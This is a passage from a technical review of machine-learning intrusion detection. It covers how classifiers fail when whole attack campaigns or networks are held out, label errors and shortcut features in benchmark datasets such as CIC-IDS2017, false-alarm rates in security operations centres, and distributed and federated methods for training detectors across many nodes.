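Campos first followed the usual practice of splitting CIC-IDS2017 at random, with 70% for training and 30% for testing. A decision tree and a random forest both reached an F1 of 0.997 at separating hostile flows from harmless ones. Campos then held out each campaign in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. Public datasets do not mark where campaigns begin and end, so in some cases Campos used day boundaries instead.

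The best F1 on the same dataset was now 0.596. The table gives the best result for each test with campaigns held out, along with two tests across datasets. Campos reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless flows that raise no alarm. Most of the false-alarm rates below are derived from balanced accuracy, but the one for the random split is derived from precision and the class sizes.

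| Test | Classifier | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, random split | random forest | 99.7% | 0.1% | 99.6% | 0.997 |
| CIC-IDS2017, campaigns held out | XGBoost | 47.4% | 2.8% | 80.1% | 0.596 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017, campaigns held out | XGBoost | 91.2% | 0.4% | 98.9% | 0.949 |
| CIC-IDS2018, campaigns held out | random forest | 68.6% | 14.2% | 87.0% | 0.767 |
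| Trained on 2017, tested on 2018 | random forest | 68.3% | 10.9% | 89.7% | 0.776 |
| Trained on 2018, tested on 2017 | random forest | 40.1% | 8.5% | 53.8% | 0.459 |

The split may not account for the whole drop from 0.997 to 0.596, because in the stricter test Campos also limited the depth of the trees and discarded some of the harmless training traffic to balance the classes. The best random forest under those conditions scored 0.519.

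The way Campos grouped the attacks also made the test harder. All the denial-of-service attacks in CIC-IDS2017 took place on one day, with five different tools. Campos merged them into one class and treated each tool as a campaign, so the classifier had to recognise an attack by a tool missing from its training data. Campos did the same with password guessing, which had one campaign against SSH (a remote login service) and one against FTP (a file transfer service). A classifier that had to name the type of attack labelled only 0.5% of the password-guessing flows correctly. Campos regards this as a conservative test of whether a classifier has learned a category of attack. The test is fair because attackers do change tools, but it is harder than recognising the same tool a week later.

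Increasing the maximum tree depth from 3 to 10 cut the random forest's detection rate from 69% to 50% on CIC-IDS2018 and XGBoost's from 91% to 77% on the corrected 2017 data. One would expect this if the deeper trees were fitting details of particular attack campaigns.

UNSW-NB15 is an exception to the general drop. With one recording period held out at a time, a random forest still reached a balanced accuracy of 99.3%. But all nine attack types occur in each of the four periods, so none was missing from the training data. When the forest classified flows by attack type, its balanced accuracy was 38.2%, and it misclassified many flows from other classes as "exploits".

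Campos also trained a separate classifier for each attack type. On CIC-IDS2018, this raised the detection rate for distributed floods from 0.2% to 68.4%, although only half of that classifier's alarms were correct.

### Wrong labels and meaningless flows

Correcting errors in CIC-IDS2017 raised the best F1 on held-out campaigns from 0.596 to 0.949, so those errors probably account for much of the drop in F1. Engelen and colleagues traced them to the program that built the network flows and to how those flows were labelled.

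CICFlowMeter ended each flow at the first FIN flag, so the few packets that followed, usually an acknowledgement and the other side's FIN, became a separate flow with the same label. These leftovers make up 25.9% of the dataset and contain nothing about the attack itself. A random forest could still identify which attack they came from, using features such as header length, because each attack tool leaves slightly different leftovers. Learning these differences helps when the same tool appears in both training and test data, but it is useless and may be harmful when the tool is new.

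The labels were based on addresses and times, so any flow between an attacking machine and its victim during the attack counted as hostile, even if the attacker sent no data. Engelen and colleagues moved these empty flows into a separate "attempted" category, which cut the web password-guessing class from 1,365 flows to 151 and the cross-site scripting class (attacks that plant hostile code in web pages) from 679 to 27. The botnet class shrank by about two-thirds because the controlling machine had refused most of the connections.

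The team rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the traffic. They then trained a random forest on each version of the dataset, using an ordinary random split and counting the attempted flows as harmless. The F1 score for botnet traffic rose from 0.60 on the old version to 0.99 on the new one. Overall accuracy did not show this improvement. It was 0.99 on both versions because harmless flows dominate the total.

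One error is in the attack itself, so relabelling cannot fix it. The tool behind the largest attack class was supposed to exhaust the server by keeping connections open, but it sent the server requests to close them.

Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the corrections to CIC-IDS2018 and produced the corrected 2017 data that Campos used. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* (2022) describes further faults in the labels and the captured packets. Goldschmidt and Chudá also list duplicated packets and inconsistent timestamps among the problems users have reported.

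Campos's result may have improved partly because the corrected test kept only successful attacks, making the task easier. Port scans and infiltration, which Campos merged into one class, make up 46% of the hostile flows in the corrected test. The classifier that named attack types recognised none of this class in the original data and most of it in the corrected data, so this class alone may explain much of the gain. Even a score of 0.949 would not be enough on an ordinary network, because if one flow in 10,000 were hostile, the classifier's error rates would mean that only 2% to 3% of the flows it flagged were hostile.

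Recording real traffic avoids the artificial attacks but makes labels harder to get. *A Data-Centric Network Traffic Dataset for Anomaly Detection* (Garabato, 2026) describes a dataset built from an institution's firewall logs and labeled by a clustering algorithm, which groups similar records. A classifier that scores well on these labels has learned to reproduce the clustering, but nobody knows how well the clusters match real attacks.

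### From the 2017 network to the 2018 network

CIC-IDS2017 and CIC-IDS2018 have the same features and largely the same attack tools, but they come from different networks. A random forest that Campos trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data detected 68% of hostile flows. This is about as good as the best result from training on some of the 2018 attack campaigns and testing on others. When trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, the forest detected only 40%.

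The precision figures exaggerate the difference between the two directions. Precision was 90% on the 2018 data and 54% on the 2017 data, although the false-alarm rate was slightly lower on the 2017 data. After Campos discarded most of the harmless 2018 traffic to make the classes closer in size, attacks made up 58% of the remaining flows, compared with 20% in 2017. With the same share of attacks in the 2017 data, the forest's precision there would have been about 87%.

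XGBoost was less predictable. Trained on 2017 data, it flagged about 0.1% of harmless 2018 flows but missed more than three-quarters of the attacks. Trained on 2018 data, it flagged 21% of harmless 2017 flows and still missed 70% of attacks. An operator who had set an alarm threshold on one network could not have predicted how many alarms it would produce on the other.

Unsupervised methods, which train without attack labels, also have this problem. Campos cites a study by Verkerken and colleagues in which four such methods performed well within each of these two datasets but worse when trained on one and tested on the other.

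### Features that give the answer away

A shortcut is a feature that separates hostile from harmless flows in one dataset for reasons unrelated to the attack. In UNSW-NB15, Flood and colleagues separated the two classes with 98% accuracy using only the protocol and the "time to live", a counter that drops by one at each router a packet passes through. The classes differ in this way because of the test network's layout, so the difference will not appear on another network. This shortcut may also help explain why the binary classifier did so well on UNSW-NB15 when recording periods were held out.

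Classifiers can also use the timestamp as a shortcut. CADE is a method for spotting attack types that were absent from training. Its published test on CIC-IDS2018 included the timestamp as a feature, although each attack in that dataset took place within a narrow period. Flood and colleagues repeated the test and got an F1 of nearly 1 for infiltration with the timestamp and 0.05 without it. With corrected labels and no timestamp, the F1 for infiltration was back above 0.99, but the F1 for SSH password guessing fell to zero. The timestamp had therefore masked both bad labels and an attack that the method could not detect.

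Some shortcuts are harder to see. Engelen and colleagues' random forest recognised botnet traffic in the original CIC-IDS2017 partly by its reset packets, which indicated refused connections. Campos found fairly high detection of cross-site scripting in CIC-IDS2018, even though flow features leave out the content of web requests, where the evidence of such an attack normally is. Campos suspects the classifier learned timing or size patterns of the simulation.

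Researchers rarely look for such problems. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers that use these datasets and found signs in only a few that anyone had examined the raw packets.

### Four small models on two other industrial networks

Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, tested four classifiers small enough for cheap industrial devices. They trained the classifiers on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from an industrial test network, and ran them unchanged on two other datasets, Gotham and WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Gotham covers 104 devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021 comes from a test version of an industrial control system. Each entry in Edge-IIoTset and Gotham describes a single packet, while each entry in WUSTL-IIoT-2021 describes a flow.

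The three datasets share few features, so the models received only 16 yes-or-no inputs. Four are TCP flags, four give the protocol, and eight show whether the source and destination ports are each absent, well-known (below 1024), registered (1024 to 49151) or dynamic (above 49151). The team used these categories because exact port numbers are a known shortcut for classifiers.

The table shows results at each dataset's natural share of attacks, 10.6% for Gotham and 7.3% for WUSTL. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the accuracy, detection rate and attack share that Hakim and colleagues report.

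| Model | F1 at home | F1 on Gotham | False-alarm rate on Gotham | F1 on WUSTL | False-alarm rate on WUSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.972 | 0.180 | 56% | 0.134 | 99% |
| Feed-forward network | 0.972 | 0.253 | 36% | 0.104 | 99% |
| Convolutional network | 0.971 | 0.192 | 39% | 0.102 | 98% |
| Recurrent network | 0.971 | 0.275 | 34% | 0.093 | 99% |

On WUSTL, the models flagged almost every record. Their precision was between 0.050 and 0.072, no better than flagging records at random, since 7.3% of the records are attacks. The decision tree detected 97.6% of the attacks, but flagging every record would have detected all of them.

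The port categories explain much of this failure. They were the five most influential inputs in both models the team examined, with 83% of the total influence in the decision tree and 73% in the feed-forward network. The tree relied most on the absence of a destination port, which applied to 40.5% of the attack records in Edge-IIoTset but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL. Replacing exact port numbers with categories left a coarser version of the same shortcut.

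WUSTL's records also contain no TCP flags, so the team filled those four inputs with zeros. Some of the drop on WUSTL may come from the missing inputs and some from the change from packets to flows. Gotham has neither problem, but the best F1 on it was still only 0.275.

Hakim and colleagues also tested the models on sets that they call balanced, where the WUSTL results looked much better. The decision tree's F1 was 0.530 instead of 0.134. Its detection rate was the same in both tests, and so was its habit of flagging nearly everything. Only the share of attacks had changed. If a share $b$ of the records is hostile, a program that flags every record has a precision of $b$ and a detection rate of 1, so

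$$F_1 = \frac{2b}{1 + b}$$

The formula gives 0.136 when attacks make up their natural share of 7.3%, which is almost exactly the tree's score. The published figures imply that attacks made up about 37% of the "balanced" WUSTL set, for which the formula gives 0.54.

The "balanced" Gotham set had only about 10% attacks, much like the natural one, and scores on the two sets hardly differed. As a result, WUSTL looked like the easier network in the balanced test and the harder one in the natural test. Comparing networks requires detection and false-alarm rates, or at least the same share of attacks in each test.

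### Retraining on local samples

A node can adapt a classifier by training it further on the node's own labelled traffic. Hakim and colleagues tried this on Gotham with samples of up to 14,805 records and tested the adapted classifiers on a separate half of the data.

The decision tree improved only with the largest sample, when its F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The recurrent network reached 0.585 with 2,961 records but got worse with more data, finishing at 0.429. The feed-forward network rose only from 0.264 to 0.289, and the convolutional network did not improve at all.

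The tree's result is not directly comparable with the others because the team retrained the tree on all the original data plus the local sample, while the neural networks trained further on the local sample alone. The recurrent and convolutional networks were trained the same way, but their results were very different. An operator therefore cannot assume that a few thousand local records will fix a classifier, and has to hold back some labelled traffic to test it. About one record in ten was an attack in this experiment, so even the 2,961-record sample contained roughly 300 labelled attacks, which is more than many organisations will have.

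### UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT

Hossain, Khan and colleagues ran a similar test in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), using UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, a dataset of IoT traffic. A random forest trained and tested on the same dataset had an accuracy of 95.1% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.8% on TON_IoT. Its accuracy was 38.1% when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, and 39.5% when the datasets were swapped.

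Logistic regression scored much higher on TON_IoT, with an accuracy of 77.8% and an F1 of 0.875, because of the mix of traffic, as with the decision tree on WUSTL. About 78% of the TON_IoT records were hostile, and the model flagged nearly all records.

On TON_IoT the forest did worse than chance, detecting 38% of attacks and flagging about 62% of harmless records. This suggests that some features had different meanings in the two datasets. Hossain and colleagues converted protocol and service names into code numbers, which would have this effect if the codes didn't match between the datasets.

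The drop is also partly due to using fewer features. The tests within one dataset used all its features, while the tests across datasets used only the seven that both datasets share. Without a score for those seven features within a single dataset, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the change of network.

### False alarms in daily operation

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's alarms and investigate attacks, seldom publish their data. The available measurements cover alarms from hand-written rules, and there are no comparable figures for trained classifiers. The measurements do show what analysts deal with before anyone adds a classifier.

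In these studies, a "false positive" can be either a wrong alarm, in which the system wrongly identifies harmless activity as an attack, or a benign trigger, in which it correctly detects the event it was set to detect but the event has an acceptable explanation. For example, a rule may report an outdated version of Java on a machine that the organisation has decided to keep. In interviews published in 2022, twenty members of operations centres generally attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

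In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues compared 115 million alarms from the network monitor of a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022 with the centre's reports on successful attacks. Analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alarms a day, and about 0.01% were connected with a successful attack.

For the alarms from 2020 onwards, the team worked with the centre's analysts to find the causes:

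- At least 27% came from real attacks that failed, mostly scans and password guessing.
- At least 49% were benign triggers. The largest groups were security tests by outside firms (2.7 million alarms), failures in the logging system (2.6 million) and outside organisations' websites that the centre hosted itself (1.4 million).
- About 24% remained unexplained.

Strictly wrong alarms must be in the unexplained group, so they make up at most about a quarter of the total if this sorting is right. But the benign-trigger category is broad, and more than a third of it consists of logging failures, which are not about suspicious traffic.

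On the day one user secretly mined cryptocurrency on the centre's machines, only one of the monitor's 24,921 alarms concerned the mining. The network alarms missed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period, and users or other tools discovered those four. The monitor mostly detected noisy behaviour after a break-in, such as scanning. It missed thefts of small amounts of data and an attacker sending a few phishing emails. In the three attacks that the team could study in enough detail, the victim's machine had an unusual combination of alarm types on the day of the attack. Such combinations might help analysts decide what to look at first.

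The supercomputing centre's network is unusually open, and Yang and colleagues warn against applying their figures to every organisation. But few other figures exist. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of methods for sorting alarms, still relies on the same 0.01% from the centre.

A second measurement comes from *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Zambon and colleagues, 2025), which covers about 30 million alarms from two customers of a commercial centre over 390 days. In that time the centre reported 42 incidents, or one for roughly every 700,000 alarms. The analysts did not have to read every alarm, because the total includes alarms from rules that the centre had already silenced. The centre counts an attack as an incident only if at least one step of it succeeded.

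A small number of rules caused most of the alarms, and most rules never fired. The noisiest rules tended to match indirect signs of an attack, to repeat the same alarm without limit, or to fire whether or not the attack had worked. Analysts commonly respond by silencing a noisy rule or adding exceptions to it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions accumulate in rule collections and tend to stay there, and each one may hide a real attack.

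Failed attacks and benign triggers also make classifiers harder to train. An approved security scan and a hostile scan can produce the same flow features. If both are labelled hostile in the training data, the classifier will flag approved scans and add to the benign triggers. Labelling the approved scan as harmless teaches the classifier to ignore some hostile scans. Yang and colleagues know of no public benchmark that models failed attacks and benign triggers separately. A better classifier cannot eliminate benign triggers using flow features alone, but a list of approved scanners can eliminate some.

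### One classifier on many networks

An operator who copies a classifier to many nodes repeats the cross-network test at each one, and the average result can hide a few very bad ones. Suppose 20 nodes each receive 100,000 harmless flows a day. The classifier has a false-alarm rate of 0.1% at the 15 nodes whose traffic resembles the training data and 10% at the other five, which is close to the random forest's rate in Campos's transfer tests. The 15 familiar nodes produce 1,500 false alarms a day and the other five produce 50,000. The overall false-alarm rate is about 2.6%, which is not close to the rate at any of the nodes.

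A realistic test of a distributed detector therefore holds out whole nodes, as Campos held out whole campaigns, and reports the results for each node. Dividing one benchmark at random among simulated nodes makes the test much easier. Every node gets a share of every large campaign, so none is unfamiliar, and near-copies of the test flows are spread across all the training sets.

Nodes can do part of the adjustment themselves. A node can easily collect recent traffic that is mostly harmless, use it to estimate its own false-alarm rate, and raise its alarm threshold if necessary. This method needs no labelled attacks, but it can't estimate how many attacks the new threshold will miss.

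The harmless activity that triggers alarms also differs between networks. The supercomputing centre's analysts could dismiss millions of alarms because they knew which firms had permission to test its network. The same traffic at another organisation could be the start of an attack. When nodes train a classifier together, one node may label a scan harmless while another labels an identical scan hostile, and both labels may be correct.

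## Training one classifier on data held by many nodes

The simplest way to train on several nodes' traffic is to copy all their labelled flows to one machine. When privacy rules or slow links prevent this, each node can train on its own flows and send either a few of those flows, a list of model weights or a set of decision trees. The resulting classifier can be identical to a centrally trained one or much worse, depending on the method and on how different the nodes' traffic is.

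A shared classifier needs all nodes to scale their features the same way, and they can work out that scaling without exchanging any flows. Each node sends its number of flows and, for every feature, the sum and the sum of squares. Adding these up across nodes gives each feature's average and standard deviation for the whole network. With 78 features, each node sends 157 numbers.

### Passing support vectors

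An SVM's boundary depends only on its support vectors, so a node can train on its own flows and send only its support vectors. *GADGET SVM* (Dutta and Nataraj, 2018) describes a 1999 design by Syed and colleagues in which a central machine trains a final SVM on the support vectors from all the nodes.

The final SVM can differ from a centrally trained one, because a flow that doesn't affect one node's SVM may affect an SVM trained on every node's flows. Suppose node A has harmless flows at (0, 0) and (−1, 4) and a hostile flow at (2, 0). Its support vectors are (0, 0) and (2, 0), so it doesn't send (−1, 4). Node B has a harmless flow at (−4, 0) and a hostile one at (−1, 5), and it sends both. The SVM trained on these four flows puts (−1, 4) on the hostile side, a false alarm, although a straight line can separate all five flows correctly.

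Caragea and colleagues corrected this in 2005 by having the central machine send the merged support vectors back to the nodes. Each node trains again with them and reports any new support vectors, and the exchange continues until the merged set stops changing. In the example, node A would now find that (−1, 4) is a support vector and send it. This procedure reaches the central solution, but Dutta and Nataraj describe it as slow because of heavy communication.

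Other designs pass support vectors from node to node around a loop. Forero and colleagues point out that the most efficient loop visits every node exactly once. Some networks have no such loop, finding one is computationally hard, and the search must be repeated whenever a node fails. Messages can also be large when harmless and hostile traffic overlap. A node with 5,000 support vectors of 78 features each sends 390,000 numbers each time, all taken from real flows.

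### Consensus between neighbours

Forero and colleagues' own method exchanges weights instead of flows. Each node $j$ has its own weights $w_j$ and constant $b_j$, and the training problem requires neighbours to agree:

$$\min \ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \lVert w_j \rVert^2 + JC \sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{n} \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_{jn}(w_j \cdot x_{jn} + b_j)\bigr)$$

$$\text{subject to } w_j = w_i \text{ and } b_j = b_i \text{ for all neighbours } i \text{ and } j$$

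Here $J$ is the number of nodes, and $x_{jn}$ and $y_{jn}$ are the features and label of flow $n$ at node $j$. The constraints tie the nodes together, so the method replaces them with penalties that each node can handle locally. Write $v_j$ for $w_j$ and $b_j$ together, and $B_j$ for the neighbours of node $j$. Each round has three steps:

1. Node $j$ finds the new $v_j$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w_j \rVert^2 + JC\sum_n \text{hinge loss} + 2\alpha_j \cdot v_j + \eta \sum_{i \in B_j} \bigl\lVert v_j - \tfrac{1}{2}(v_j^{\text{old}} + v_i^{\text{old}}) \bigr\rVert^2$$

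2. It sends the new $v_j$ to its neighbours.
3. When their values arrive, it updates its record of past disagreement:

$$\alpha_j \leftarrow \alpha_j + \tfrac{\eta}{2}\sum_{i \in B_j}(v_j - v_i)$$

The $\eta$ term pulls each node towards the midpoint between its own previous weights and each neighbour's. The $\alpha_j$ term adds a push towards agreement that builds up for as long as neighbours disagree. If two neighbours give a feature the weights 0.2 and 0.6 and $\eta = 1$, then $\alpha$ falls by 0.2 at the first node and rises by 0.2 at the second. In the next round, these changes favour a higher weight at the first node and a lower weight at the second.

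The result equals the centrally trained linear SVM if the network is connected, meaning that a path of neighbours links any two nodes. Neighbours must agree on $w$ and $b$, so all nodes in a connected network have the same values. The term $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ then appears $J$ times, and the factor $J$ already multiplies the losses. The objective is therefore $J$ times the central one, and the same $w$ and $b$ minimise both. Forero and colleagues prove that the rounds converge to this solution for any positive $\eta$.

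The proof doesn't depend on which node holds which examples. In one test, 25 nodes learned to tell handwritten 2s from 9s, although each node had examples of only one digit and could not have trained a classifier alone. The shared classifier came close to the best achievable error. The proof guarantees equality only as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and the published runs took between 400 and 3,000 rounds. If a failed node cuts the network in two, each part converges to a classifier for its own data.

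Kernels weaken the guarantee because the weights now belong to the kernel's larger space, which may have too many dimensions for nodes to exchange them. The nodes instead agree on the scores of $L$ reference points $r_1, \dots, r_L$. Node $j$'s classifier becomes

$$f_j(x) = \sum_n a_{jn} K(x_{jn}, x) + \sum_{l=1}^{L} c_{jl} K(r_l, x) + b_j$$

The first sum runs over the node's own flows, which it doesn't share, so two nodes can give the same flow different scores unless that flow is a reference point. More reference points bring the nodes' scores closer together but make messages longer. An even grid of reference points is impractical for 78 features because just two values per feature would give about $3 \times 10^{23}$ points. The nodes would therefore have to draw points at random.

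Forero and colleagues tested the kernel version on medical records split among five nodes. For diabetes, the error rate was 34.5% with local training, 28.9% with consensus on 300 points and 24.4% with central training. For Parkinson's disease, the error rate was about 31% with consensus and 18% with central training. Rescaling the features cut the consensus error to 24%.

### What the messages cost

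With 78 features, a node sends each neighbour 79 numbers per consensus round, or 23,700 over 300 rounds. Forwarding 100,000 flows to a central machine takes 7.8 million numbers, about 330 times as many. Even 3,000 rounds would take only 237,000. A node with about 300 flows or fewer saves nothing, because forwarding 300 flows also takes about 23,700 numbers. A node must also wait for all its neighbours before it can finish a round, so 300 rounds may take a long time on a slow network even though the messages are small.

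Forero and colleagues compared consensus with support-vector passing on a ring of 30 nodes, each holding 20 examples with two features each. To reach an error rate of 11.6%, the nodes sent 1,260 numbers with consensus and 8,758 with support-vector passing. Relaying every example around the ring to a single node would have meant sending 13,500, so support-vector passing reduced the amount sent by only about a third.

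### Gossip training

In gossip training, each node repeatedly exchanges information with one randomly chosen neighbour. Dutta and Nataraj's method, GADGET, alternates between a training step and an averaging step. At training step $t$, a node picks one of its own flows at random. If the flow is on the wrong side of the boundary or inside the margin, the node updates its weights:

$$w \leftarrow \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{t}\right) w + \tfrac{1}{\lambda t}\, y\,x$$

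Otherwise it only multiplies them by $1 - 1/t$. The setting $\lambda$ has the opposite effect to $C$, so a larger $\lambda$ favours a wider margin.

The nodes then average their weights with a protocol called Push-Sum. For each weight, a node has a running sum, which starts at its own value, and a counter, which starts at 1. It sends part of both to a neighbour, and its estimate of the average is the sum divided by the counter. Suppose node A starts with 0.2 and node B with 0.6:

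| Step | A's sum and counter | A's estimate | B's sum and counter | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20, 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60, 1.00 | 0.60 |
| A sends half to B | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70, 1.50 | 0.47 |
| B sends half to A | 0.45, 1.25 | 0.36 | 0.35, 0.75 | 0.47 |

The sums always add up to 0.8 and the counters to 2, so both estimates move towards the true average of 0.4.

Gossip needs no server or fixed route, and it can continue when the network changes. Its messages are about as small as those of the consensus SVM, but each training step requires several, and more if information spreads slowly, as it does around a long ring. The averages are also approximate. Dutta and Nataraj's error bound contains terms that do not shrink with more training steps, so it doesn't guarantee that training reaches the central solution.

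The experiments used ten simulated nodes and six datasets of text, images and census records, divided evenly among the nodes. None of the datasets contained network traffic. On four datasets, gossip was up to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than a central version of the same algorithm. On the other two, it was more than 8 points more accurate, probably because the central version had not finished training. The central version reached only 69% and 76% on those two, while another SVM program reached 84% and 93%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how close gossip comes to a well-trained central SVM.

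### Federated averaging

Federated averaging is the standard algorithm for federated learning, in which nodes keep their data and send model updates to a server. McMahan and colleagues introduced it in 2017. Doriguzzi-Corin, Cretti and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning in the Wild*, describe the usual cycle. The server sends the current model to a selection of nodes, which this literature calls clients. Each client trains the model on its own flows, often for one or more full passes, and returns the result. The server then averages the returned models, weighting each by the client's number of training flows $n_i$:

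$$w^{\text{new}} = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{\sum_k n_k}\, w_i$$

If a client with 90,000 flows returns a weight of 0.2 and one with 10,000 flows returns 0.6, the new weight is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.24$.

This works for any classifier with a fixed number of parameters, including linear SVMs and neural networks. Because clients train a lot between messages, they may need fewer rounds than the consensus SVM. But training stops if the server fails.

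Model size matters most on slow links. In *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, Galal (2026) considered farm sensors that communicate over LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power radio network. Twenty rounds of training a neural network with 28,450 parameters would require 4.6 hours of transmission. At the same rate, a linear SVM with 79 parameters would need about 46 seconds.

### Pooling trees

Nodes can build a shared random forest by pooling their trees. Each node trains some trees on its own flows and sends them to a server, which combines them all into one forest and sends it back. One exchange is enough, but the trees can be large. The 22.5 MB forest in Tolay's comparison takes up as much space as the features of about 72,000 flows.

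A random forest already trains its trees on random samples, so pooling trees from different nodes should lose little accuracy when all nodes see similar traffic. Pooling can fail badly when traffic differs between nodes. Suppose ten nodes contribute 30 trees each and only one node has seen password guessing. If the other nodes' trees label the attack harmless, it gets 30 hostile votes out of 300 and the forest misses it. Lowering the threshold to 30 votes would catch the attack, but then the trees from any single node could raise a false alarm.

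Boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost, are harder to pool because each tree is of little use without the ones before it. Nodes can still average the scores of their complete boosted models.

### How uneven data pulls local models apart

Federated averaging can converge to the wrong weights even when every client is honest and trains perfectly. Suppose two clients have the same number of flows and the model has a single weight $w$. Client A's loss is $(w - 1)^2$, lowest at $w = 1$, and client B's is $9w^2$, lowest at $w = 0$. Central training would minimise the sum of the two losses, giving $w = 0.1$, which is closer to B's minimum because B's loss rises more steeply.

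If both clients train to completion, they return 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5. In the next round they start from 0.5 and return 1 and 0 again, so more rounds do not help. If each client takes only one small step per round, the average of their steps reduces the combined loss, and the weight approaches 0.1. Shorter local training brings the result closer to the result of central training but requires more messages.

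Several variants are designed to limit this drift. FedProx adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w_{\text{global}} \rVert^2$ to each client's loss to keep its weights close to the shared model. In the example, $\mu = 2$ lowers the result from 0.5 to about 0.36. The penalty resembles the $\eta$ term in the consensus SVM, but FedProx has no equivalent of $\alpha$ to remove the remaining error. SCAFFOLD has a similar correction, which adjusts each client's steps by the difference between its own direction and the average.

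Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues tested these methods with 15 clients, training a small neural network to separate hostile flows from harmless ones. Each client had harmless traffic and one type of flood attack, and the clients' training sets ranged from 323 flows to 1.48 million.

| Method | Average F1 | Web flood (323 flows) | LDAP flood (646 flows) | LOIC flood (161,060 flows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
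| Federated averaging | 0.889 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| FedProx | 0.856 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| SCAFFOLD | 0.871 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| FLAD | 0.978 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Weighting by sample count probably hurt the two smallest clients, since 323 flows are less than 0.01% of the total. The weighting doesn't explain the poor result for LOIC, an attack tool whose client had more training flows than most. LOIC's flood uses TCP, and its features differ from those of most of the other attacks, which use UDP, a simpler transport protocol.

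FLAD did best by assigning more training to clients whose traffic the shared model classified badly and by giving all returned models equal weight. Its lead on the hardest attacks is probably too large to be explained by bias in the comparison, although Doriguzzi-Corin is also one of FLAD's inventors and the other methods ran for as many rounds as FLAD needed.

Gad, Fadlullah and Fouda (2025), in *A Robust Federated Learning Approach for Combating Attacks Against IoT Systems*, found a much larger drop on CICIoT2023. Federated averaging reached 86.3% accuracy with five clients and evenly mixed data, but only 28.9% with seven clients that each had a different category of attack. FedProx fell from 93.3% to 71.9% and SCAFFOLD from 96.2% to 18.8%, although the team questions its SCAFFOLD run because the reported loss was exactly zero.

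Much of the difference between these studies' results probably comes from their different classification tasks. Gad and colleagues' classifier appears to have been required to identify the type of attack, so a client with only web attacks learned never to label traffic as a flood. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues' test used only two labels, and every client had examples of both.

Galal found that giving each client the traffic of one type of farm sensor, or of one farm, lowered macro F1 only slightly, by at most 0.0037 compared with an even split. Attacks in that dataset do not belong to particular sensors, so dividing it by sensor distributes the harmless traffic unevenly but not necessarily the attacks. Uneven data seems to do the most damage when whole classes are missing from some nodes.

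### Local, central and federated training compared

*Hierarchical Personalized Federated Learning for Fine-Grained Intrusion Detection* (Azad and Atkison, 2026) compared all three kinds of training on CIC-IDS2017. Azad and Atkison simulated six clients in two groups of three. They gave most flows of each main attack type to one client and small shares to the others. The same neural network sorted flows into harmless traffic and seven kinds of attack. They also tested an adapted version, which starts with federated averaging, continues within each group and ends with further training at each client.

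The table gives macro F1 on test data like each client's own and on a mixture from the whole network.

| Training | Client's own mix of traffic | Mixture from the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 0.829 | 0.591 |
| Central | 0.796 | 0.684 |
| Federated averaging | 0.718 | 0.687 |
| Federated, then adapted | 0.832 | 0.639 |

On a client's own mix of traffic, local training did as well as the adapted version, since the difference of 0.003 is much smaller than the variation between runs. Local training did slightly better when the team used fewer attack categories. Federated training helped with attacks that mostly occurred at other clients. On the network-wide mixture, federated averaging matched central training, and both did much better than local training.

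The macro F1 scores exaggerate some of the differences because they give an attack class with only 14 flows in the clients' test data the same weight as harmless traffic. On the network-wide mixture, local training labelled 95.3% of flows correctly, compared with 98.0% for central training and federated averaging. On the clients' own mix, the adapted version detected 97% of hostile flows and falsely flagged 0.58% of harmless ones. At those rates, if one flow in 10,000 were hostile, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

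Federated averaging did not save bandwidth in this experiment. Azad and Atkison put its traffic at 380 MB for the task with eight classes. Uploading the training data once would have taken less than a third of that, about 112 MB for roughly 444,000 flows with 63 features each at four bytes per number. Privacy would be the better reason to use federated averaging here.

Central training doesn't always outperform federated training. *Federated Naive Bayes with Real Mixture of Gaussians and Institutional Governance Regularization* (2026) tested naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent, on CIC-IDS2017. The central model had an F1 of 0.535, lower than two federated versions at 0.756 and 0.677. The paper attributes this to class imbalance, which made the central model favour the larger class. A federated detector may therefore beat a central one because the central one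 is a weak baseline.

Most of these tests do little to prevent leakage. Azad and Atkison removed exact duplicates but don't describe separating flows by attack campaign or day, so several clients' training sets probably contained near-copies of the test flows. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues held back 10% of each client's flows, and Gad and colleagues held back 20% of each attack category, but neither team mentions keeping campaigns separate. Their scores may therefore be too high, though the large drops with uneven data are harder to explain by leakage.

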